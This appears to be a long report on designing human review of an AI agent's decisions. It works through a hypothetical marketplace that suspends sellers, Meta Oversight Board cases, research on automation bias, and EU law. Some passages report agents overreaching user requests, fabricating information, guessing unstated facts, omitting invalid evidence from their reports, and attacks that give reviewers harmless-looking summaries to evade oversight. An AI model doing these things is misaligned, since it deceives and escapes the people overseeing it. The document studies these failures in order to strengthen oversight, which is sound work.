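Discretionary review should at least avoid some of the fatigue of reviewing every action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because a tired reviewer will approve a malicious action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified approval fatigue as a core weakness of reviewing each action.

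But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue can explain why the share they caught fell from 17% to 5%, but not why it started so low.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. They may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they saw fewer prompts and the prompts were in plain language, but the tasks and people differed too much to be sure.

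Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance and then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. The share of overreach this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Its members mostly chose the rule "ask", and when the agent asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. The two designs differed in other ways too, but fewer prompts didn't guarantee closer checking. Participants in every group reported a lot of control, so a reviewer's sense of being in control is poor evidence that the review works.

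The people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, the marketplace's staff could approve or refuse all 100,000 suspensions in about 220 hours. But nobody could read the phone seller's invoices in eight seconds. In the same 220 hours, the panel could spend more than an hour on each of its 200 cases.

Some prompts give even a rested reviewer too little information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had blanket approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a setup script without showing what the script will do, so a person who approves the command is approving code they haven't seen.

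### The record as it stood

A reviewer needs to see what the agent saw when it made its decision. Suppose the phone seller's supplier was missing from an official business register in March but appears there in May. A reviewer who looks only at the current register may conclude that the agent misread it. The seller gets her shop back either way, but engineers would waste time looking for the cause of a misreading that never happened.

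Reconstructing the record later can be difficult. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check a web-browsing agent's work. The agent had sometimes taken a screenshot before the page loaded, or cited text without scrolling down to show it, so the researchers had to return to the websites and capture the missing material themselves. A panel that opens a case months later may find that the page has changed or disappeared.

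The record must also cover the whole run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer with the full record would have a chance to notice the contradiction.

The same paper shows why a short label is a poor substitute. In 44 runs, a checking step wrongly approved something. Sixteen of these failures began with a bad decision, 16 with fabricated information, and the rest with a corrupted handoff between agents, a misread observation or a defective brief. The label "verification failed" fits all 44, but a reviewer would have to trace a claim to its source to detect a fabrication, and open the original document to detect a misreading.

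The reviewer should also know which part of the system produced the result. In one set of benchmark runs, the software around the agents produced the final answer almost half the time. If the marketplace's register lookup timed out and the software recorded "supplier not found", the agent may have reasoned correctly from a false statement.

### The evidence and the agent's account of it

An agent's report on its own work can leave out the problem. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data analyses that include points where they should stop because the evidence is invalid. Experts who read the agents' reports estimated that the reports acted on invalid evidence at 47% of these points (interval 31% to 61%). Of the 32 failures they sampled, 15 led to reports that left out the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute. A reviewer who read only those reports would have had little reason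 to suspect an error.

Asking another model to check the report may not solve this. Three language models that judged the same reports agreed only moderately with the experts, and disagreed with one another about how often the agents had acted on invalid evidence. An attacker could also manipulate what the reviewer reads. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to give human reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

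People can believe a false record even when the correct information is on the same screen. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 participants, one person asked an agent to add two side dishes to a pizza order. The participant believed the log, which listed three items in the order, although the browser showed only two. In another task, the agent had to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. It guessed the child's price in its answers to six participants, and only three of them noticed.

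Giving reviewers the entire record is not a good solution either, because participants found it long and repetitive. The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants gave the right verdict on 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and on 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the flowchart may also have contributed, because it makes the agent's process prominent, and people who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable.

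In the third study, an improved interface helped participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The marketplace should therefore judge a new review screen by how many mistakes people find with it, because they could become faster and more confident without finding more.

An explanation helps most when the reviewer can check it easily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI in some settings but reduced it when checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. For the phone seller, a useful explanation would show the tax number on her invoice beside the register entry, whereas a fluent paragraph about "patterns consistent with forgery" would give the reviewer nothing to check.

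### Time and competence

An article on the legal site Mondaq points out that a reviewer who has to clear several hundred items by the end of the day has the formal but not the practical power to reject them. The study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly finds that software practitioners adjust their oversight according to time pressure and trust, as well as risk.

Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. They gave up a correct judgement for incorrect advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and the rate was similar with and without time pressure. Their errors in these cases appeared to be larger under time pressure, but there were few such cases and the paper gives only descriptive figures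 for them.

The marketplace can record how long each file stays open. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) suggests that experts could use time stamps to look for signs of inattention. If a reviewer upholds 12 suspensions in ten minutes, something is wrong with the reviews. A file staying open for an hour is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read it carefully, since they may have been away from their desk.

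Competent reviewers are less likely to accept an AI system's mistakes, but they still accept some. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on easy identification tasks in which an AI system gave wrong advice. The cadets followed the wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, and the public 18.2%. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

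If a panel performed like those experts and reviewed 200 petitions, 41 of them from wrongly suspended sellers, it would reopen only about 18 of those 41 shops, along with about 16 that the agent had correctly closed. The earlier estimates were based on a much better reviewer, and the marketplace would have to test whether it has one.

The panel also needs more than one kind of knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes experts in the subject from oversight experts, who train to detect failures in AI systems. In the phone seller's case, someone from the phone trade may know that small suppliers often leave a field blank on their invoices, and an oversight expert may know that the agent tends to confuse a blank field with one it failed to read.

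### Independence and the power to reverse

A panel that reports to the agent's managers has reasons to avoid finding the agent's mistakes. Reversing a decision may embarrass a colleague, delay a software release or lower a metric tied to someone's bonus. The case for independent reviewers is based more on incentives like these than on experiments, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that over-reliance on automated systems appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

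The marketplace could have the panel report to someone with no responsibility for the agent's performance, and let neither the panel nor the agent's team decide the other's pay or promotion. The panel should also be able to get records directly. If the agent's team assembles every file, it can influence the outcome by choosing what to include, even without meaning to.

Reviewers need to be able to act on their doubts. The experts in *EduPanel* tended to express less agreement with planted errors, but they revised their own ratings about as rarely when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Similarly, a reviewer at the marketplace could write "invoice looks genuine" in the notes and still uphold the suspension.

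Some American agencies require staff to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval before they depart from an algorithm's recommendation. This may discourage careless reversals, but it also makes agreement the easier choice for busy staff. The marketplace should ask for equally detailed reasons whether the reviewer upholds a suspension or lifts it.

Setting a quota of reversals would overcorrect. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that efforts to reduce over-reliance can also lead people to discount good output. If the agent is wrong in 2% of a random sample, a reviewer who reverses 15% of that sample is probably reversing correct decisions.

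Finally, a reviewer's power to reverse a decision has to work in practice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes conditions for effective human review, recommends testing a reviewer's power to halt a system and measuring how long the halt takes. The marketplace could test whether a panel member's order to reopen a shop takes effect the same day or waits a week in an engineer's queue.

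### Green's case against relying on human oversight

A panel could meet all these conditions on paper and still review badly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies from around the world. Green argues that most evidence shows people can't perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe and by shifting blame for mistakes from the leaders who adopted an algorithm to the staff who operate it.

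Much of his evidence concerns automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead them to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. Police in London, for instance, judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. People may also trust an explanation that doesn't reflect how the algorithm works.

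When people do override an algorithm, they often do it in the wrong cases. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. An algorithm can also change how people think about a case without them noticing. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

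Green's example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

More recent research is mixed. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed patients better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. It also describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they had visual explanations.

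How far Green's argument applies to the marketplace depends on what its panel can find out. Many of his examples involve predictions that a judge cannot check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The panel, however, can telephone a supplier to check whether it issued an invoice. The seller may also provide evidence that the agent never had. Green himself notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

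His objection is much stronger if the agent suspends new sellers because it predicts they will commit fraud. A panel member looking at the same data has no obvious advantage over the agent, and may add only personal prejudice. The marketplace might then do better to improve the agent or stop letting it make the decision.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval before it begins, rather than that governments simply remove the humans. The marketplace has no electorate to give that approval, but it can still collect the evidence. *READY or Not* similarly treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption.

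### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Green cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Organisations automate a task because machines do it better than people, then ask those people to supervise the machines. The work left to people is harder than the original task, and their skills can decline without practice.

A discretionary panel may avoid part of this problem. If five members share 200 full reviews a month, each completes about two every working day, which is plenty of practice. A board that met twice a year would get much less. But the marketplace's panel sees mainly disputed cases, so its members may forget what an ordinary forged invoice looks like. The marketplace may also run short of future panel members if the agent has replaced the junior staff who used to learn by deciding simple suspensions.

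*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers regularly practise without the machine's help. Panel members could decide a few ordinary suspensions each month from the raw documents alone. This is a sensible precaution, but the paper doesn't test it, and the research on lost skills mostly concerns people who work alongside automated systems every day.

### Judging first and planting test cases

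Another way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's. Green and *Trusting the Tool* both cite evidence that this helps. It doesn't remove the problem, though. The pathology experts also judged first, and they still changed their minds to agree with the AI 67 times, 29 times for the better and 38 times for the worse.

A reviewer on the panel knows that the agent suspended the seller, because only suspended sellers petition. But the panel can hide the agent's reasons and confidence until the reviewer has written down a first view of the invoices. In the random audit, the marketplace could go further by mixing suspensions with clearances and not telling the reviewer which is which.

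The marketplace could test whether the review works by planting old cases in which the truth later became clear. Each month it could slip ten of them, with the names changed, into the panel's work, five wrongly decided and five correctly decided. It needs both kinds because a reviewer who reversed everything would catch every planted mistake but also overturn the correct decisions. The files should have no connection to live accounts, so that a test can't close or reopen a real shop.

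Ten planted cases would use 5% of the panel's reviews. A single month's results would be unreliable, because a panel that catches 80% of mistakes in the long run would still miss at least two of the five planted mistakes in about a quarter of months. After a year, with 60 planted mistakes, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish a panel that catches 80% from one that catches 44%.

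Planted mistakes may also keep reviewers alert. They would probably help most in the random audit, where 50 real cases contain only about one mistake and a reviewer can easily fall into the habit of agreeing. Petitions already contain plenty of real mistakes, since about one in five sellers has a good case.

### A file for the marketplace's panel

Software that the agent can't alter should assemble the file and preserve the original records. For the phone seller, it could contain the following:

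| Part of the file | Contents in the phone seller's case |
|---|---|
| Question | Did her supplier issue these invoices? |
| Original evidence | The scans exactly as she uploaded them, with dates |
| Record at the time | The register's response, any failed lookups, the rules in force and the agent's software version |
| Gaps and assumptions | The agent didn't contact the supplier and treated a missing tax number as a sign of forgery |
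| Seller's reply | Her petition and her supplier's signed statement, marked as evidence that the agent didn't have |
| Agent's account | Its reasons and confidence, hidden until the reviewer records a first judgement |
| Reviewer's record | First and final judgements, reasons for any change, checks made and time spent |

The reviewer should first see a short page with a link from each statement to the document that supports it. The full log of the agent's actions should also be available.

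The reviewer's own record matters because, as the Mondaq article notes, an approval may show that someone agreed but not what they looked at or why. If the phone seller loses, her file should show whether anyone contacted her supplier.

Some files will arrive without the original scans, and the reviewer can't tell from the agent's explanation alone whether it misread them. The panel should then demand the scans or ask the seller to send them again. If nobody can produce them, the marketplace should not count the suspension as reviewed and upheld.

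## What a ruling changes beyond its own case

Suppose a reviewer calls the phone seller's supplier and learns that the invoices are genuine. The panel then rules that a missing tax number doesn't by itself prove forgery. The ruling can reopen the seller's shop, but its effect on other sellers depends largely on what the marketplace had built before the case.

| Possible effect | In the phone seller's case | What the marketplace needs beforehand |
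|---|---|---|
| Pause during review | She trades while the panel decides, but the marketplace holds her takings | A restricted account status and a time limit |
| Reversal | Her shop reopens | A named person who must carry out the order, and a deadline |
| Repair | She recovers her listings, ratings and money | Saved copies, and a record of everything the suspension set off |
| Reopening like cases | Other sellers with the same kind of invoice get a second look | Logs that staff can search by features of a document |
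| Changing the rule | The policy no longer treats a missing tax number as proof | Numbered policy versions, and a record of which one governed each decision |
| Changing the agent | The agent handles the next such invoice differently | Test cases with known answers, and a way to restore the old version |
| Checking later | Reviewers sample similar cases after some months | A date, reserved review time and an owner outside the agent's team |

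### Pausing, reversing and repairing

Pausing a suspension during review protects an honest seller, but it also lets a fraudster keep selling. Suppose a review takes ten days, during which a wrong suspension costs the seller $3,000 and pausing a correct one costs buyers $10,000. A pause is then worthwhile only if the chance that the suspension is wrong exceeds about 77%, far above the 20% assumed for a typical petition.

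The marketplace could instead let the seller trade but hold her takings until the ruling, so it can refund buyers if necessary. If the delay costs an honest seller $200 and a fraudster can still do $500 of damage, holding the takings is better than keeping the shop closed, as long as the chance of a mistake is above about 15%.

That compromise requires a setting between open and closed. Instagram has few such settings, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta stops an Instagram account from broadcasting live before disabling it permanently, but doesn't suspend it temporarily. The Board suggested a read-only period as an intermediate penalty. The same setting could serve as a partial pause during a review.

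Reversing a decision may leave some of its consequences in place. Some people who commented on that case had opened a new account to get help with a banned one, then lost the new account for breaking the rule against returning after a ban. If the phone seller had opened a second shop and the agent had closed it for the same reason, reopening the first would not reopen the second. The marketplace's records should therefore link each penalty to the decision that caused it. Someone also needs the authority to refund fees or pay compensation for lost business.

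### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest, redrawn to show three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because a human reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a Media Matching Service bank for material from criminal organisations. The bank stores a digital fingerprint of each image. Software compares these fingerprints with posts across the platform, and it automatically removed copies of the cartoon.

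The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of those appeals, or 98%. Yet the image stayed in the bank. Reviewers decided whether a particular post broke the rules, and restoring that post did not change the fingerprint, so the software could keep removing other copies, including those posted by users who never appealed.

The user whose case reached the Board was apparently one of the five whose appeals to Meta had failed. The other 210 had their posts back and nothing left to petition about. If Meta's reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, the Board might never have heard of the fault. A higher review body that sees only failed appeals can miss a problem because the reviewers below it keep correcting the individual errors the problem causes.

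Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image entered the bank, and the successful appeals triggered an alert to engineers around the time Meta removed the post. A month later, the image was still in the bank. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for re-reviewing it. An alert needs a named owner and a deadline, or an image may stay in the bank even after successful appeals.

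Once the Board selected the case, Meta restored the post and reversed all the remaining removals and the resulting penalties. The Board never published how many there were because Meta barred it from doing so.

The Board recommended that Meta reassess images with many successful appeals, limit the time it takes to remove a wrongly banked image from the bank, and publish error rates. Meta partly agreed to the first recommendation in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023. It expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of items after a small number of successful appeals, if successes are common enough relative to failures. Reviewers then recheck the items and can move harmless ones to an "ignore" bank, which prevents further removals.

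Meta also promised to work towards time limits for every bank, though not the same limit for all of them. It declined to publish error rates in the form requested, arguing that figures for one bank could mislead because later steps may correct some mistakes.

The marketplace would have to set its circuit breaker to trip after only a few reversals. By the earlier estimate, a fault that wrongly suspends 300 sellers a month might bring the panel six cases in that time. Even if the panel recognised every mistake, a breaker that needed 20 reversals would take more than three months to trip, while one that needed three would trip in the first month. The agent would then stop suspending sellers on that ground alone and send such cases to routine reviewers until the panel had ruled.

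### Which cases are alike

Meta could find copies of the cartoon by their fingerprint, but some copies might need different treatment, such as one posted with a caption threatening a particular officer. The Board's charter therefore requires Meta to assess whether it can apply a ruling to identical content with "parallel context".

Cases involving invoices are harder to match. The marketplace could search for every suspension that involved an invoice with a blank tax field, provided that the logs record which fields were blank. Searching only for other phone dealers could miss furniture sellers about whom the agent made the same mistake. Searching for cases in which the agent cited a missing tax number could also miss some, because the agent's explanation may leave out what drove the decision.

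Someone must also decide how far back to look for affected cases. A fault that began with a software update six months ago may have affected 1,800 sellers, and if the marketplace deletes original scans after three months, it can no longer check half of those cases. Reopening a case should not depend on a petition, since most of these sellers never sent one.

### A ruling that upheld the decision

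The Board's account ban decision of June 2026 concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist. She complained to Meta employees she knew, who twice passed her complaints to internal teams. After the first review, Meta removed a post that insulted her. After the second, it found the bullseye posts and permanently disabled the account. Meta then referred its own decision to the Board.

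In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a notice from January, Meta promised to implement the Board's decision. The Board upheld the ban, so Meta had nothing to reverse.

Most of the criticism concerned Meta's wider system. Its public rules were scattered and sometimes contradictory. One page listed five strikes (recorded violations) as the threshold for a possible 30-day posting ban, while another listed ten. Numbered policy versions should prevent this kind of error if public pages, staff manuals and the agent's instructions all use the same version.

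The Board also received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many believed that Meta had automated these decisions, even on appeal, and some said it had rejected their appeals within moments. The ban under review was different, because Meta's internal experts had imposed it. The Board called many of the reports about appeals anecdotal but treated them as a reason to set out principles.

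Under these principles, platforms should explain their rules clearly and tell users which rule they broke, what penalty followed, how to appeal and what part automation played. They should let users give written reasons for an appeal and prioritize borderline cases for human review. Rerunning the same automated process on the same inputs doesn't count as an effective appeal. The Board also called on companies to publish detailed figures on disabled accounts and to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.

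These principles are not formal recommendations. The Board explained that the case was a pilot and that it expected to issue recommendations in later account cases. Meta has committed to answer the Board's recommendations publicly, so the principles didn't require a formal response. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* nonetheless described one principle, a dashboard showing users their violations and appeals, as a Board recommendation.

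A further opportunity came in December 2026, when the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a case about an Instagram account that Meta had disabled because of its name and profile picture. The account had posted nothing else. Meta referred this case too, and the account holder hadn't appealed.

### Binding rulings and non-binding advice

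The Board's case decisions bind Meta, but its recommendations about rules and software are only advice. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, updated in June 2026, commits the company to respond publicly within 60 days, but the company can refuse the recommendation. In the cartoon case, the Board could order Meta to restore one user's post but could only advise Meta to improve the system that had removed every copy.

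Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that Meta had responded to by the end of 2025. The report's appendix covers those with recent updates, and Meta lists 21 entries as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and two as needing no further updates. Neither count gives an overall rate of implementation, because the first only measures responses and the second covers only half a year of updates.

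The overall figure in circulation, that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations, comes from a Board report summarised in a blog post, *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025).

Any such percentage depends on what counts as implementation. Meta's "complete" status includes partial implementation. In one case, the Board asked Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, an older research tool, access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. The Board would consider this implemented when Meta provided a list of former users and figures showing that at least 75% had received access in time. Meta declined to provide the list, citing privacy, and marked the recommendation complete because it had improved the application process.

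The Oversight Board checks for itself whether Meta has implemented its recommendations. The Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains that a committee of Board members uses public information and internal Meta data to sort recommendations into seven categories. One is for recommendations that Meta says it has implemented, or describes as work it already does, without publishing the evidence. The committee grades Meta's first response separately, and a good grade doesn't guarantee that Meta will act. For example, the Board rated Meta's answer to a request for a public list of "dangerous" organisations as comprehensive, but Meta declined the request after assessing its feasibility.

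Evidence of what happened to users is more useful than either side's labels, though it can be hard to interpret. According to the blog post, Instagram posts containing the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" rose by 29% after a Board decision in 2022. A change in enforcement or in the protests could explain the rise.

Letting the marketplace's panel only advise on rules and software would be a serious weakness, because a single fault can affect many sellers. There is still a case for limiting the panel's power, since a panel that has studied one seller's invoices may not foresee how a new instruction will affect 100,000 suspensions. The marketplace could let the panel make binding decisions about the result, such as no suspensions for a missing tax number alone, while engineers choose the method and the panel's staff test whether it works.

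### Why a written ruling does not bind an agent

A lower-court judge can read a Supreme Court opinion, follow its reasons and work out whether a new case resembles the old one. A judge who ignores it also risks reversal. An AI agent's decisions depend on its training, the instructions and documents it receives with each case, and the software around it. A ruling in the panel's archive affects none of these until someone turns it into a rule, a test or training data.

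Adding a rule is the quickest way to apply a ruling to other cases. Engineers can add a sentence to the agent's instructions or program the software to block certain suspensions. If they tell the agent to ignore missing tax numbers, it may clear a forger whose invoice has a blank tax field and a copied signature, but if they mention only phone dealers, the rule won't help furniture sellers. If they paste the whole ruling into the instructions, the agent may not interpret it as the panel intended. When a human decision is wrong, software that applies it exactly repeats the error, as happened with Meta's matching bank.

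A test is a set of cases with known answers that a new version of the agent must decide correctly before it goes live. Testing doesn't change the agent, but it can stop a bad version from reaching sellers. It can also give false reassurance if engineers adjust the agent until it passes those cases while it still fails on slightly different ones.

An agent learns from the examples in its training data. The Board recommended that Meta audit the data it uses to train systems for detecting hateful content and add examples of emojis in all languages. In April 2026 Meta agreed to do this in full. In the marketplace, if every new example shows an honest seller with a blank tax field, the agent may wrongly learn that a blank field is a sign of honesty. Retraining can also change its decisions about goods and documents that had nothing to do with the ruling.

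### From the phone seller's ruling to a tested change

Suppose the marketplace searches last month's suspensions and finds 1,500 that involved an invoice without a tax number. In 1,100 of them, the file contained other signs of forgery, and we assume for simplicity that all 1,100 sellers were forgers. In the other 400, the missing tax number was the only sign.

Routine reviewers contact the suppliers in those 400 cases and find that 300 invoices are genuine and 100 are forged. At 20 minutes a case, this takes about 133 hours and uses none of the panel's 200 reviews. The marketplace reopens 300 shops and has 400 cases with reliable answers, which it can use to test changes to the agent.

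The engineers receive half of the 400 cases to work with. The panel's staff keep the other half hidden, so that nobody can adjust the agent to fit them, and add 200 of the 1,100 cases with other signs of forgery. They then test two possible instructions. These results are invented:

| Version | Honest sellers suspended (of 150) | Forgers cleared, no other signs (of 50) | Forgers cleared, other signs present (of 200) |
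|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore missing tax numbers | 6 | 48 | 30 |
| If the number is missing, check with the supplier first | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Over a full month, the instruction to ignore missing numbers would cut wrongful suspensions of this kind from 300 to about 12. It would also clear about 261 forgers, including some whom other evidence should have exposed. The instruction to check with the supplier would leave about 18 honest sellers suspended and clear about 21 forgers. Both instructions comply with the ruling, but the second protects buyers much better. The first would have done better in a test that used only the 300 honest sellers.

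Under the second version, the agent should also take the supplier's telephone number from the business register, because a forger could print an accomplice's number on the invoice. If the supplier hasn't replied within, say, five working days, the case should go to a routine reviewer. The marketplace could then try the new version on a tenth of relevant cases for a week, compare its decisions with the old version's, and return to the old version if something unexpected happened.

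The ruling should give each step an owner and a deadline. For example, the operations manager might have one day to reopen the phone seller's shop, the head of routine review two weeks to finish the 400 cases, and the lead engineer a month to produce a version that passes the hidden test. If the engineer misses the deadline, the circuit breaker should stay on so that the old suspensions don't resume.

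### Checking that the change held

A correction to one system may not reach the others. In August 2025 Meta responded to a recommendation for automatic alerts when its list of banned symbols caused spikes in wrongful removals. The Board described the alerts as similar to a system Meta had created after the cartoon case, so the earlier system evidently didn't cover symbols. As of June 2026, Meta listed the recommendation as still being assessed for feasibility.

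A more visible failure followed in October 2026, when Meta removed accounts belonging to No Kings, a movement protesting some of President Trump's policies, on a weekend of planned demonstrations. According to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), Meta said an automated system had reacted mainly to a spike in the account's "reading" behaviour. The Board replied that it had repeatedly warned about excessive enforcement at times of political tension, and it thought that including the accounts in Meta's existing cross-check programme would probably have prevented the error. The incident doesn't show that the repairs to the image banks failed, because the trigger wasn't a matched image.

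Replacing the agent can also undo a correction. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it is beginning to use more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules. The marketplace should rerun its hidden cases whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the software that reads invoices. It should also add new cases from time to time, because forgers will change their methods.

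For live decisions, a small sample can be enough if it targets the right category. The old version was wrong in 20% of suspensions involving a blank tax field, and the new one should be wrong in about 1.5%. If routine reviewers check 30 such suspensions and recognise every mistake, they have about a 99% chance of finding at least two if the old fault has fully returned, but only about a 7% chance if the change has held. They should also check some clearances, in case the new version lets more forgers through.

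## What the law requires

The marketplace has less freedom in designing its panel if it suspends sellers in the European Union. EU law entitles most of those sellers to a decision on their complaints, and a panel that can decline petitions doesn't meet that requirement on its own. The panel may still choose its cases, but only if someone else decides the complaints it declines.

Elsewhere, what the law requires depends on where the affected person lives, what the agent decides and how much a human was involved. The rules below are as of December 2026, when some had just taken effect and others were still to come.

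### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

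The right to human intervention matters only once an exception applies. If none does, the agent may not make the decision alone, and offering an appeal afterwards doesn't make the decision lawful.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud, and for permanently deactivating those whose ratings stayed low. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts the fine at almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. Uber has appealed. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, which evidently describes the same case without naming Uber, reports that 171 people had complained and that no human had assessed the deactivations.

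A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person make each decision, but National Law Review advises that routinely approving a system's recommendation is unlikely to be enough, and that the reviewer needs the information, authority and ability to depart from it.

The GDPR also gives an organisation one month to respond to a request, or up to three if requests are complex or numerous. The organisation may refuse only requests it can show to be manifestly unfounded or excessive, so it cannot turn one away because its review panel has run out of time for the month.

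Article 22 protects people, not companies. The phone seller can rely on it if she trades under her own name, but if she trades through a company, the marketplace may argue that its decision was about the company, not her.

These rules may change. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the original proposal Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026 that change seemed to be gone from a draft circulating among member states, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

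The EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Summaries in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) list several amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. Negotiations begin only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the existing article still applies.

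Lewis Silkin explains that, under a smaller amendment in the Council's text, a request for personal data could count as excessive if the organisation can demonstrate an abusive intention, for instance when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. If regulators applied this to requests for human review, the marketplace might be able to refuse petitions that one fraudster had mass-produced with an AI tool. It still couldn't refuse honest sellers' petitions just for using the same template.

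### Oversight of a system under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. This oversight is different from human review of individual cases.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The article specifically mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article gives an affected person a right to have the overseers review their case.

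Article 86 gives affected people a right only to an explanation. If an employer rejects an applicant after a high-risk system ranks her low because of a gap in her employment, she can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The explanation may help her bring a complaint under another law, but Article 86 doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider her application.

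A discretionary panel could fit this kind of duty fairly well. It could sample the system's decisions, look for patterns of error and stop the system when necessary, without answering every applicant. But the employer would also need people to oversee the system while it runs, because a panel that meets once a month can't stop it on the day it goes wrong.

The EU has postponed most of these duties through the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which became law in summer 2026. The requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. It is less clear whether the right to an explanation is also postponed, because Article 86, which grants it, is in a different chapter of the Act from the oversight duties.

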